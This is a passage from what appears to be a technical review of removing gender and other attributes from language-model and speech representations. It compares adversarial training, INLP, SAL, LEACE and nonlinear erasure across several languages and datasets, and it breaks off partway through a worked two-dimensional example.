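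Barrett and colleagues applied attackers trained on tweets to hotel reviews, but an attacker trained on reviews might have found other signs of gender in the same representations. Similarly, if an English-trained attacker fails on Polish texts, gender may still be encoded in Polish, but differently. A sound test would train a new attacker on Polish labels and evaluate it on Polish authors who were not in its training data.

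Adversarial training usually reduces leakage, by an amount that varies with the attribute and task, but it does not reliably remove the attribute, even in English. The results for gender and age are less reliable than those for race because leakage was small to begin with and the data come from a single collection of 436 authors.

### Erasing what a linear classifier can read

Linear erasure leaves the encoder unchanged and applies a fixed calculation to the finished representations, rather than training two networks against each other. It aims to stop every linear classifier from predicting the attribute. Such a classifier multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) calls an attribute guarded against a family of classifiers if none of them can predict it better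 than by always guessing the largest group. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) gives a version with a tolerance, in which the information that the family can extract about the attribute must be smaller than a chosen ε.

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender. Its weights form a vector w.
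2. Remove the part of every representation x that lies along w, replacing x with x − (w·x / w·w)w.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the results, and repeat until a new one does no better than guessing.

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then w·x = 2 and w·w = 1, so x becomes (0.8, −0.6). The classifier's weighted total is now zero for this text and every other, so it can no longer predict gender. Step 3 is needed because other directions may still reveal gender. It also adds the check that adversarial training lacks, because each round trains a new classifier.

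On word vectors, 35 rounds of learning a direction from data and removing it reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it only to 80.7%. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers on BERT's 768-dimensional representations, and accuracy at predicting occupations fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

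Removing gender information may not require many rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed only the direction between the two groups' average vectors. This single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the rest of the embedding space less.

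Spectral attribute removal (SAL) also avoids the rounds. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) compute the covariance between each number in the representation and the attribute, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, then ranks directions by their covariance with the attribute, and SAL removes the top ones. On word vectors, removing two directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the attribute to 50.2%. On BERT representations of the biographies, SAL took 0.35 seconds to compute, while INLP took 35 minutes.

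SAL also needs fewer labels. In one test on tweets, each method had only 5,000 texts labelled by race. Sentiment accuracy stayed at 76% with SAL but fell to 57% with INLP. This makes SAL attractive for languages with little labelled data. A later multilingual method builds on it, but the 2022 experiments used only English.

### What LEACE guarantees

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that linear erasure is complete, meaning no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, if and only if every group has the same average representation. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for that group's average representation. If women and men have the same average representation, the classifier's average output is therefore the same for both. For any convex loss, such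 as cross-entropy, replacing the varying outputs within each group with their average can't increase the expected loss. Because that average is the same for both groups, it is a constant guess, and the best constant guess has an expected loss at least as low as the classifier's.

Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. For an attribute with two values, the formula reduces to

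x ← x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where μ is the average of all representations, δ is the women's average minus the men's, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the representation vary together. (The full formula also covers cases where Σ has no inverse.) The fraction is a single number for each text, so LEACE only ever moves a representation along δ. On average the fraction is exactly 1 higher for women than for men, so subtracting that many multiples of δ closes the gap.

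On BERT representations of the biographies, LEACE reduced linear prediction of gender to chance, while occupation accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The theorem behind LEACE also shows that SAL, with suitable settings, achieves complete linear erasure, although it changes the representations more than necessary. INLP has no formula for erasure and runs until new classifiers fail to predict the attribute, which can take dozens of rounds.

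### Why a linear guarantee is not a general one

Four invented texts show the gap. Two are by women, with representations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two are by men, with representations (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the theorem applies and LEACE would change nothing. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy can do no better than give every text a 50% probability of being by a woman. But the theorem limits loss, not accuracy, and the linear rule "a woman if the two numbers sum to more than 1" still gets three of the four texts right. A nonlinear classifier can get all four right by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

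Nonlinear classifiers can still detect an attribute after the information that linear classifiers use has been removed. After INLP had reduced linear prediction of gender from word vectors to chance, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same vectors, and it predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. Shao, Ziser and Cohen found that nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after SAL had removed 30 directions. Their variant for nonlinear information, kSAL, first transforms the representations with a mathematical function called a kernel. It prevents classifiers that use the same kernel from predicting the attribute, but they caution that other classifiers may still find it.

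This limits how well linear erasure can replace adversarial training. Linear erasure's guarantee holds if the next step is a linear occupation classifier, but not if developers pass the representation through further neural layers. An adversary with a hidden layer can detect nonlinear patterns, so adversarial training targets a wider class of classifiers, but without a guarantee for any of them.

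### Nonlinear erasure in 2025 and 2026

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method could prevent every nonlinear classifier from recovering an attribute without damaging the representation, unless the method's designers knew in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain gender in encrypted form, and erasing it would be at least as hard as breaking the encryption. Recent methods have brought the accuracy of the attackers that researchers actually use much closer to chance.

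*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) matches the whole distribution of representations across groups, not only the averages. In some settings, this brought attackers close to random guessing. The attribute became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, but fewer dimensions also leave less room for other information.

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, repeatedly transforms the representations to reduce a statistic that captures both linear and nonlinear dependence on the attribute. In their tests, it reduced the accuracy of nonlinear attackers to near chance on all three datasets. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, measured how Obliviator affects occupation prediction from BERT representations of the biographies. With gender prediction at about 56%, close to the accuracy of always guessing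 "male", Obliviator left occupation accuracy at about 61% with occupation labels and 56% without them. Their own method left it at about 74%.

Simai and colleagues train a network to compress each representation and then rebuild it. The rebuilding step also receives the person's gender, so the compressed version does not need to contain it, and a penalty discourages any remaining dependence on gender. They prove that no classifier can learn anything about gender from the compressed version if the rebuilding is perfect and the dependence is zero. The proof assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping, and it does not guarantee that training will reach those conditions. In practice, the evidence for removal is still that particular attackers failed to recover gender.

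How much accuracy is lost also depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues erased gender from the representations of DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter model with only a mild loss of occupation accuracy when their method used occupation labels. They suggest that larger models keep gender and occupation more separate to begin with.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified a limit that better training cannot remove. Suppose that 10% of the women in a collection and 40% of the men are surgeons, and everyone else is a nurse. A linear score gives every surgeon 1 and every nurse 0, so it averages 0.1 for women and 0.4 for men. Linear erasure must make those averages equal, for example by lowering every man's score by 0.3. Male surgeons then score 0.7 and female surgeons 1, so the score reveals gender to anyone who knows the person is a surgeon.

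He et al. prove that when the task and the attribute are associated, a representation that still contains linear information about the task cannot hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each task category. They tested LEACE on 85 pairs of facial attributes with four image encoders, and information about the attribute survived within categories in all four. The experiments used images, but the proof applies to any vectors. Ravfogel et al. had anticipated the problem in 2020 by training each INLP classifier on people from a single occupation. He et al. propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each category instead of overall.

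LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to compute the correction. On new data from the same source, if the attribute's original signal is strong, the squared difference remaining between the group averages grows in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of labelled texts. For a 768-number representation, that ratio is about 0.02 with the 31,691 gender-labelled English hate-speech tweets and 0.94 with the 816 Portuguese ones. Applying the English correction to Portuguese would avoid this shortage of labels, but the guarantee would not cover the result, because the averages for Portuguese-speaking women and men may differ along another direction.

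## Adversarial debiasing tested in languages other than English

Elazar and Goldberg measured leakage only in English tweets. Other researchers have trained adversaries on texts or speech in German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Danish, Turkish, Romanian and Chinese. Their experiments bear on the first claim in the argument for transfer, that adversarial training removes the attribute in the language that supplied the labels. They do not test transfer itself, because success in German with German labels and in Turkish with Turkish labels does not show that the German debiasing would have helped with Turkish texts. Shao and colleagues use "multilingual debiasing" to mean methods that use source languages to reduce bias in a target language. None of the text classifiers below fits that definition, because each adversary had labels in every language the researchers tested it on.

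The results still matter for transfer. If an adversary trained with Turkish labels failed, one trained only on English would probably fail too, because it would have to do the same task without those labels. A possible exception is a language with only a few hundred labelled texts, where an adversary might learn more from a large English collection than from those texts.

### Translated talks in four languages

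Dayanik and Padó wanted texts that differed as little as possible except in language. They collected 1,518 TED talks, all originally in English, that volunteers had translated into German, Spanish, French and Turkish. They determined each speaker's gender from the pronouns in online biographies, and used the website's tags to sort the talks into science and technology or other topics. The same labels applied to all four translations of a talk.

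Half of the men's talks were about science or technology, compared with only 38% of the women's. A classifier can therefore use signs of gender to guess the topic, and vice versa. The researchers trained a topic classifier in each language and compared its F1 scores on men's and women's talks. Without an adversary, the classifier scored about four points higher on the women's talks, presumably because their topics were less evenly split and so easier to guess. The researchers then added a gender adversary with λ = 1.

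| Language | Topic F1 before | Topic F1 after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81.2 | 81.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Spanish | 80.0 | 80.0 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| French | 81.5 | 80.2 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Turkish | 80.2 | 78.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

In German, the F1 gap between women's and men's talks almost disappeared, and overall performance stayed the same. The gap narrowed mostly because F1 on women's talks fell from 84.0 to 81.2, while F1 on men's talks rose from 80.0 to 80.8. In Turkish, the classifier got worse for both groups and the gap hardly changed.

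These differences between languages rest on few talks. Each test set held about 304, about 95 of them by women, so a gap of four points is roughly four women's talks. Averaging over five random splits makes the figures steadier, but the splits all draw on the same speakers. The researchers also used a different version of BERT for each language, and different groups had trained these versions on different texts, so some of the contrast between German and Turkish may come from the models rather than the languages.

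It is unclear how much gender information the debiased encoders still contained, because Dayanik and Padó did not train a new gender classifier on them. Before debiasing, a classifier trained on the frozen encoders reached F1 scores between 66 and 69, compared with 57 for always guessing "male". For the debiased encoders, they report the adversary's own scores, which were 39.8 in German, 22.6 in Spanish and Turkish, and 14.0 in French. They take the drop as a sign that the training worked. But a classifier that called every speaker a woman would score about 15, so scores this low suggest that the encoder had learned to make the adversary answer wrongly. A new classifier could score 57 by always guessing "male", and might do better.

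### Why debiasing failed in the other direction

Dayanik and Padó also swapped the two attributes, training a gender classifier and using the adversary to remove topic information. Topic is not a demographic attribute, but the experiment helps explain when adversarial training can work.

Even before debiasing, the languages differed much more on this task than on topic classification. The table gives results for λ = 0.2. The gap is now the difference in F1 between talks on science and technology and talks on other topics.

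| Language | Gender F1 before | Gender F1 after | Topic gap before | Topic gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 70.8 | 68.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 66.2 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| French | 82.4 | 82.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Turkish | 70.4 | 66.4 | 8.8 | 4.4 |

The gap closed without harming the classifier only in French, and it grew in German. A λ close to 1 had worked for topic classification, but it reduced the gender classifiers in all four languages to about 57, the score for always guessing "male". The French classifier was the last to collapse as λ rose.

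The researchers explain this by grammar. In the French for "I was born", the participle takes a feminine ending when the speaker is a woman ("je suis née" rather than "je suis né"). The German, Spanish and Turkish translations do not show the speaker's gender. French marks gender on most adjectives and many nouns, Spanish and German do so less consistently, and Turkish not at all. The French classifier can therefore recognise women by their word endings. The others rely more on the talk's topic, which is why they made more errors on talks that did not fit the usual pattern for the speaker's gender.

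Suppose a Turkish gender classifier relies on "galaxy" and "software" as signs of a man and "school" and "family" as signs of a woman. All four words are also signs of the topic, so an adversary that predicts the topic makes the encoder suppress them, and the gender classifier has no other words to use. A topic classifier debiased against gender may lose the same four words, but it can still use hundreds of others that reveal the topic but little about gender. In French, the gender classifier can still use gendered word endings after the topic words are suppressed.

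Dayanik and Padó describe this in terms of overlapping sets of features. If two attributes share some features and each also has its own, adversarial training can remove the shared ones and leave both attributes predictable. But if every feature that reveals one attribute also reveals the other, removing the shared features makes the first attribute unpredictable. They stress that real representations lie between these extremes.

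This account fits the collapse of the gender classifiers better than it fits the topic classifier results. Before debiasing, the German and Turkish gender classifiers scored almost the same (70.8 and 70.4), and both relied on topic. Yet the gender adversary closed the gap in German topic classification and barely changed it in Turkish. The researchers suggest that this was because the Turkish adversary largely penalised cues that the topic classifier needed. But the same problem should have occurred in German, at least in part. The Spanish result is also unexplained. Spanish marks gender on many adjectives and participles, but its gender classifier scored ten points lower than the French one.

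If the account is right, it is also a reason to doubt that debiasing transfers across languages. A gender adversary trained on Turkish would learn mostly topic cues, so an encoder could defeat it without hiding the gender marked by French word endings. Dayanik and Padó could not check this because their four encoders share no parameters.

The talks are translations from English, so they do not show how Turkish-speaking women choose their own words. But the gendered endings in the French versions appear because French grammar required the translator to choose between "né" and "née". The experiment therefore isolates the effect of grammar, since the content stays the same.

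### Reviews and tweets in seven languages

Huang (2022), in *Easy Adaptation to Mitigate Gender Bias in Multilingual Text Classification*, tested an adversary as a baseline for a different debiasing method. The study used two collections of texts that people had written in each language. The first contains Trustpilot reviews in English, French, German and Danish, which the classifier sorts into positive and negative. The second contains tweets in English, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, which the classifier checks for hate speech. Both collections label the writer's gender in every language.

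The classifier was a recurrent network that started from pretrained multilingual word vectors. To measure unfairness, Huang compares each gender's error rates with the overall rates:

Unfairness = Σ |FPR(g) − FPR| + Σ |FNR(g) − FNR|

FPR is the false-positive rate and FNR is the false-negative rate. Each sum runs over women and men. If a classifier wrongly flags 12% of harmless tweets by women, 9% of those by men and 10% overall, the first sum is 2 + 1 = 3 percentage points. The table shows averages over three runs.

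| Texts | Number of texts | F1 before | F1 with adversary | Unfairness before | Unfairness with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reviews | 358,219 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| French reviews | 324,358 | 80.6 | 83.4 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| German reviews | 115,367 | 80.4 | 85.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Danish reviews | 882,080 | 86.8 | 88.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| English tweets | 44,253 | 82.0 | 82.9 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
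| Spanish tweets | 4,831 | 65.3 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 12.0 |
| Italian tweets | 2,361 | 62.3 | 57.9 | 30.9 | 22.1 |
| Portuguese tweets | 1,852 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 44.1 | 23.1 |

Unfairness fell in six of the eight cases, stayed the same for English reviews and more than tripled for French reviews. It roughly halved on Spanish and Portuguese tweets. The Spanish classifier also became much worse at finding hate speech, while the Portuguese classifier apparently became much better at it.

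A drop in unfairness means little if the classifier has stopped working. One that never flags a tweet has the same error rates for everyone and scores a perfect zero. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model and Evaluation*, describe such a case as "false fairness". They applied an existing sentence-level debiasing method to hate-speech tweets in five languages, with the author's age as the attribute. In Spanish, the gap in false-positive rates shrank from 2.8 points to 0.6. But the classifier's AUC, the chance that it rates a random hateful tweet above a random harmless one, fell from 0.80 to 0.49, no better than a coin toss. (Lin and colleagues also test two "adversarial" baselines. These perturb the model's word vectors during training and are a different technique from a classifier that predicts the author's traits.)

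Huang's Spanish classifier did not break down to that extent. Its AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.65, so the fairness improvement may be partly real and partly a result of poorer detection. For Portuguese, F1 rose by nine points but AUC stayed at 0.76, so the adversary did not make the network better at ranking tweets. It probably shifted the scores so that the cut-off between hateful and harmless tweets fell in a better place, and this can change the unfairness score too.

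The Portuguese sample is also tiny. Huang kept 10% of each collection for testing, leaving 185 Portuguese tweets in the test set. About 41 of these contain hate speech, and if hate speech is equally common in women's and men's tweets, about 18 of the 41 are by men. Missing one more of those 18 would then raise the men's false-negative rate by over five percentage points. Lin and colleagues trace the 1,852 Portuguese tweets to only 600 users, so a random split can put the same person's tweets in both the training set and the test set.

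The French reviews do not have this problem, since the test set contains about 32,000. But before any debiasing, the recurrent network had an unusually low unfairness score of 1.5 on them, compared with 7.7 for logistic regression and 4.6 for BERT. All three baseline debiasing methods that Huang applied to the network raised its score, to between 4.4 and 5.1. In Portuguese, the undebiased network had an unusually high score of 44.1, compared with 12.8 for logistic regression and 19.9 for BERT, and all three methods lowered it. Even with the adversary, the network was less fair than logistic regression. The largest improvement and the largest deterioration in the table both began from an extreme score. When a first measurement is extreme partly by chance, almost any change to the training will bring the next one closer to normal.

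One of the two comparison methods without an adversary gives more or less weight to each training text to offset the link between gendered words and the labels. On Spanish tweets, it gave an F1 score of 54.0 and unfairness of 13.4, almost the same as with the adversary. The loss of accuracy may therefore have more to do with this collection and this network than with adversarial training.

The other method hides gendered words from the classifier and uses no gender labels for the texts' authors. Huang translated an English list of gendered words into the other six languages with a multilingual dictionary, so this is one part of the study that did transfer an English resource to other languages. On the recurrent network, hiding the words lowered unfairness in Spanish from 25.9 to 14.2 and in Portuguese from 44.1 to 20.6. With BERT, though, it raised unfairness in Portuguese from 19.9 to 26.4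 and in Italian from 12.9 to 23.2.

### Court rulings with language as the attribute

Only one of these classification studies trained an adversary on a single encoder shared by several languages, and the attribute to be removed in that experiment was the language itself. In *FairLex*, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) assembled four collections of court cases to compare methods for making classifiers equally accurate across groups, including adversarial removal as Elazar and Goldberg designed it.

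The Swiss collection contains more than 85,000 decisions of the Federal Supreme Court in German, French and Italian. The model has to predict whether the court approved the plaintiff's request, at least in part. Chalkidis and colleagues trained a small six-layer model derived from XLM-R on decisions up to 2014 and tested it on decisions from 2017 to 2020. Of the training cases, 60% were in German, 35% in French and 5% in Italian. With ordinary training, F1 was 68.2 on German cases, 70.6 on French and 65.2 on Italian.

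Disparity is the standard deviation of the groups' F1 scores. For these three, the average F1 is 68.0 and the disparity is about 2.2. (The comparison of methods gives 67.8 and 2.1 for the same set-up.) An adversary was then trained to predict which language a case was in, while the encoder learned to prevent it. Average F1 fell to 62.6 and disparity rose to 5.1. F1 on the worst-performing language fell from 65.0 to 59.0.

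Some of that damage came from balanced sampling, in which each training batch contains equally many cases from each group. Chalkidis and colleagues used it with all the group methods. It raised the share of Italian cases in the training material from 5% to a third, so the model saw the same 3,072 cases repeatedly. Balanced sampling by itself lowered average F1 to 66.4 and raised disparity to 3.5. The adversary lowered F1 by a further 3.8 points and raised disparity by a further 1.6.

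The table compares this with other attributes and courts. Each cell gives average F1, followed by disparity in brackets.

| Court and attribute | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Balanced sampling and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, language | 67.8 (2.1) | 66.4 (3.5) | 62.6 (5.1) |
| Switzerland, area of law | 69.4 (9.6) | 67.1 (9.3) | 65.6 (12.4) |
| Switzerland, region | 69.7 (2.9) | 67.9 (3.0) | 67.4 (3.2) |
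| China, defendant's gender | 60.2 (0.6) | 59.4 (0.7) | 53.3 (1.3) |
| China, region | 59.3 (3.5) | 58.2 (3.1) | 53.5 (2.5) |
| European Court of Human Rights, applicant's gender | 57.5 (3.1) | 57.8 (3.3) | 54.6 (3.2) |
| US Supreme Court, liberal or conservative ruling | 78.1 (1.6) | 77.1 (1.3) | 41.0 (0.8) |

Compared with balanced sampling alone, the adversary lowered average F1 on all ten of the benchmark's attributes and reduced disparity on only three. One was the direction of US rulings, where the classifier had nearly stopped working. The reduction was slight for the other two, the region of Chinese courts and the gender of applicants to the European Court of Human Rights.

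The Chinese court cases are the only non-English data with gender as the attribute. The model predicted how severe a crime was, in six grades based on the length of the prison sentence. Women were 8% of the defendants in the training data. Even so, ordinary training gave F1 scores of 60.3 for men and 60.1 for women, which left almost no gap to close. Adding the adversary lowered accuracy by seven points with no benefit.

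Another method, group distributionally robust optimisation, narrowed the Swiss gap. It gives more weight during training to whichever group has the highest loss. It raised average F1 to 70.5 and cut disparity to 0.6. On area of law, however, it reduced average F1 from 69.4 to 57.5. Chalkidis and colleagues found no method that did best across the collections.

A few words are enough to tell Italian from German, so a language adversary has an easy task, and the encoder probably has to change a great deal to defeat it. A gender adversary has much weaker signals to work with. The Swiss result is therefore poor evidence about removing gender, but it is relevant to adding a second adversary to make the encoder hide each text's language, in the hope that English and Polish representations would merge. In the Swiss experiment, a language adversary made the model less accurate and less equal across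 languages. A smaller λ might have done less harm.

### Machine translation

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022) used an adversary on a system that translates English into French or German. Translation systems often assign genders by stereotype. In one of their examples, a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design", and the system without debiasing translates "developer" as the masculine "le promoteur" and "she" as "il".

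The researchers fine-tuned T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, separately for each pair of languages, on 100,000 sentence pairs that contained a gendered pronoun. The adversary received the encoder's representation of the sentence and tried to predict its gender. The sentences had no gender labels, so the researchers derived the gender in two ways. The first method assigns 1 to a sentence with a feminine pronoun, −1 to one with a masculine pronoun and 0 to one with both. The second finds the main direction in which the model's representations of ten word pairs, such as "he" and "she", differ, and measures how far the sentence lies along it. They used the update rule from Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, which removes the part of the task gradient that would help the adversary.

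They tested with WinoMT, a set of English sentences balanced between men and women and between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped roles. In the table, the gender gap is the difference in F1 between sentences about men and those about women. The role gap is the difference in accuracy between stereotyped roles, such as a male doctor, and counter-stereotyped ones, such as a female doctor. BLEU measures general translation quality by comparing the output with human translations.

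| System | BLEU | Gender gap | Gender translated correctly | Role gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, no adversary | 30.7 | 18.8 | 53.5% | 15.3 |
| French, gender from direction | 29.2 | 2.7 | 64.9% | 9.0 |
| French, gender from pronouns | 33.0 | 4.8 | 62.9% | 14.9 |
| German, no adversary | 28.4 | 27.5 | 53.7% | 1.5 |
| German, gender from direction | 31.5 | 2.4 | 72.7% | 7.3 |
| German, gender from pronouns | 29.9 | 10.0 | 78.9% | 0.8 |

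Using the gender direction shrank the gender gap by 86% in French and 91% in German, and general quality held up. These are among the best results for an adversary outside English classification, but the same method increased the German role gap from 1.5 to 7.3 points. An attempt with Czech, using about a tenth as much data, had problems with translation quality.

The debiased system still had information about gender. To write "la développeure" where the old system wrote "le promoteur", the French decoder needs information from the encoder that the sentence refers to a woman, and it used that information more often than before. The adversary seems to have weakened the system's tendency to infer gender from occupation, which gave the pronoun more influence. That is the right outcome for a translator, but the argument for transfer requires the gender information to be removed.

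In this study, an adversary applied to representations of English sentences changed how a model wrote about women in French and German. This doesn't show transfer between languages, because each system trained on 100,000 translations into its own target language while the adversary was active, so the debiasing used both French and German data. A test of transfer would debias the encoder using French and then measure gender errors in German.

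### Romanian and other speech

Speech recognition researchers used adversarial training for accents and demographic groups before most of the work on multilingual text. In 2018, *Domain Adversarial Training for Accented Speech Recognition* treated standard and accented Mandarin as two domains, as Ganin and Lempitsky had done with two sets of images, to reduce the need for costly labelling of accented recordings. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field, describes gradient reversal as the foundational strategy for this kind of debiasing. It also notes that the standard method reverses the gradient equally for every moment of a recording, although signs of a speaker's group may be concentrated in a few places.

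In *ROMPAR*, Avram, Antonie and colleagues (2026) apply adversarial debiasing to current speech models. They collected 17.8 hours of parliamentary speech from Romania and Moldova, and annotators labelled each speaker's gender, age group and dialect. Men speak in 67% of the clips, and 54% of the clips are in standard Romanian rather than the Moldavian dialect. The researchers fine-tuned five large speech recognition models with three adversaries, one for each attribute, using labels from the same collection as the test recordings.

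Training was unstable. Avram and colleagues dealt with this by shrinking λ as training went on:

λ(t) = 0.5 · exp(−0.0001 · t)

where t is the number of training steps. This is the reverse of Ganin and Lempitsky's schedule, in which λ starts at zero and grows. Here the encoder is meant to shed demographic information early and concentrate on transcription later.

The parts of the system were tested on Parakeet, the most accurate of the five models, and measured by word error rate, where lower is better. Some versions also used a separate language model to help choose the words, especially the last word, because a small share of the recordings cut off partway through it.

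| Version of Parakeet | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No adversary, no language model | 16.20% |
| Language model only | 15.75% |
| Three adversaries with shrinking λ, no language model | 15.38% |
| Language model and three adversaries, constant λ | 20.15% |
| Language model and three adversaries, shrinking λ | 14.88% |

The adversaries seriously harmed performance when λ was constant, but lowered the error rate by 0.8 or 0.9 points when it decreased, depending on whether the language model was used. When the researchers used one adversary at a time, the dialect adversary helped most.

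The schedule made a surprisingly large difference given how little it changed λ. With 11,912 training clips, batches of 64 and 20 passes through the data, training took about 3,700 steps, during which λ fell only from 0.5 to about 0.34. If that reduction separates the best result from the worst, the training was probably close to breaking down, and the same settings might fail on another collection.

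Avram and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can reduce bias between speakers, but they give only overall error rates, so the gain could have gone to Moldavian speakers, Romanian speakers or both. Nobody trained an attacker to test whether the encoder still revealed a speaker's gender. Results for Dutch show why error rates for each group matter. In *Mitigating bias against non-native accents*, adversarial training narrowed the gap between native and non-native speakers but made recognition of native speakers worse.

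### Effects of language and effects of the dataset

The TED talks are the only texts here in which the language changes while the speakers, topics and labels stay the same. They are therefore the best evidence that language itself matters, although the pretrained models changed too. The available cues differed by language. In French, the classifier could use word endings that reveal gender whatever the topic, while in Turkish it had to rely on the topic.

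Huang's study uses a different dataset for each language. Hate speech makes up 36% of the Spanish tweets and 22% of the Portuguese, women wrote 46% of the Spanish tweets and 55% of the Portuguese, and the Spanish dataset is more than twice as large. Any of these differences could explain why F1 fell in one language and rose in the other. Grammar is unlikely to be the reason, since Spanish and Portuguese mark gender in very similar ways.

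Results within a single language also vary by task. Training with a gender adversary did not change accuracy on Spanish topic classification but lowered F1 on Spanish hate-speech detection by almost 11 points. In French, it narrowed the gap in topic classification and widened it in reviews. Results vary more in English than in any other language in these studies. Adversarial training slightly improved F1 on English tweets and reviews, but lowered it by three points on human rights cases when the attribute was gender and by 37 points on US Supreme Court cases when the attribute was the direction of the ruling.

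Training one model on several languages can change its fairness and accuracy even without debiasing. When Lin and colleagues trained one model on tweets in all five languages, instead of a separate model for each, the average gap in false-positive rates between age groups fell from 9.2 points to 6.5. In Italian, however, the gap rose from 2.3 to 5.5, and the F1 score for Portuguese dropped from 65.5 to 54.8. A transfer study that compared a debiased multilingual model with separate undebiased ones could not separate the effect of the adversary from the effect of combining languages.

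## Whether languages share one encoding of gender and other attributes

The second claim in the argument for transfer is that a model encodes the attribute in the same way in other languages. Gonen and colleagues tested this for gender in mBERT, using biographies in English, French and Spanish. They used Google's released model without further training and represented each biography as the average of its last-layer vectors, a list of 768 numbers.

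A classifier with no information about gender could do no better than always guessing "male", which is correct for 53.7% of the English biographies, 71.5% of the French and 72.6% of the Spanish.

### Prediction transfers but removal does not

The researchers trained a linear gender classifier in each language and applied it, unchanged, to the other two.

| Classifier trained on | English biographies | French biographies | Spanish biographies |
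|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3% | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| French | 98.1% | 97.5% | 84.1% |
| Spanish | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.0% |

Every classifier trained in another language scored within three points of the one trained in the target language. The English figures are so high that the biographies probably still contained pronouns such as "she" and "his".

Next, they ran 100 rounds of INLP in each language. Each round removed a direction that a linear classifier had used to predict gender. They then applied the removal learned in each language to all three sets of biographies and measured how well a linear classifier could still predict gender.

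| Biographies | Before removal | Removal learned from English | Removal learned from French | Removal learned from Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3% | 53.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| French | 97.8% | 95.1% | 71.4% | 94.9% |
| Spanish | 85.7% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 72.5% |

When removal was learned and tested in the same language, the accuracy of linear classifiers fell to the majority rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. When it was learned in one language and tested in another, accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. That eliminated 3% or 4% of the leakage (accuracy above the majority rate) in English, about 10% in French and just under a quarter in Spanish. The share was largest in Spanish because Spanish had less leakage to begin with.

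Accuracy at predicting occupations is consistent with this. Gender and occupation are correlated, so removing gender information also removes some information about occupation. Removal learned in the same language lowered occupation accuracy by 1.8 points in English, 4.8 in French and 6.0 in Spanish. Removal learned in another language never lowered it by more than 0.7 points, because it had removed so little gender information.

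### A few shared directions and many separate ones

Gonen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of directions that predict gender. INLP finds these one at a time, roughly from most to least predictive. If the strongest directions are similar across languages and the weaker ones are not, a classifier can transfer by using a single strong direction. Removal fails to transfer because it has to eliminate every direction that a new classifier could use, including the weaker ones.

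They tested this in three ways. First, they compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Among the 10,000 pairings of 100 English directions with 100 French ones, the three highest similarities were between the two first directions (0.777), the two second directions (0.597) and the two third directions (0.453). The absolute similarity averaged 0.037 over all pairings, and random directions in a space of 768 dimensions would average about 0.029, so beyond the first few, the English and French directions are almost unrelated. Even the first English and first French directions are 39 degrees apart, so removing only the French one would leave 63% of the length of the English one.

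They also checked how well each direction predicts gender in the other languages. The first two or three directions did about as well in those languages as in their own, but the results for later directions diverged.

The last test measured how much the sets of directions overlap as a whole. The researchers kept only the part of each English representation that lies along the 100 English gender directions, then removed the French gender directions from it and measured how much the representations still varied. No variation would remain if the sets were identical, and all of it would remain if they were completely separate. The result was in between, and removing the French directions took away more variation than removing the same number of random directions, so the sets overlap more than expected by chance.

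### The same pattern in two dimensions

An invented example shows how predicting gender can carry over to another language when removing it does not. Each text is represented by two numbers. The first reflects signs of gender that English and French share, such as "she" and "elle". The second reflects gendered word endings, as in the French "née". English lacks these endings, so in English texts the second number varies for reasons unrelated to gender.

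| Text | Representation | After removal learned from English |
|---|---|---|
| English, about a woman | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| English, about a woman | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| English, about a man | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| English, about a man | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| French, about a woman | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
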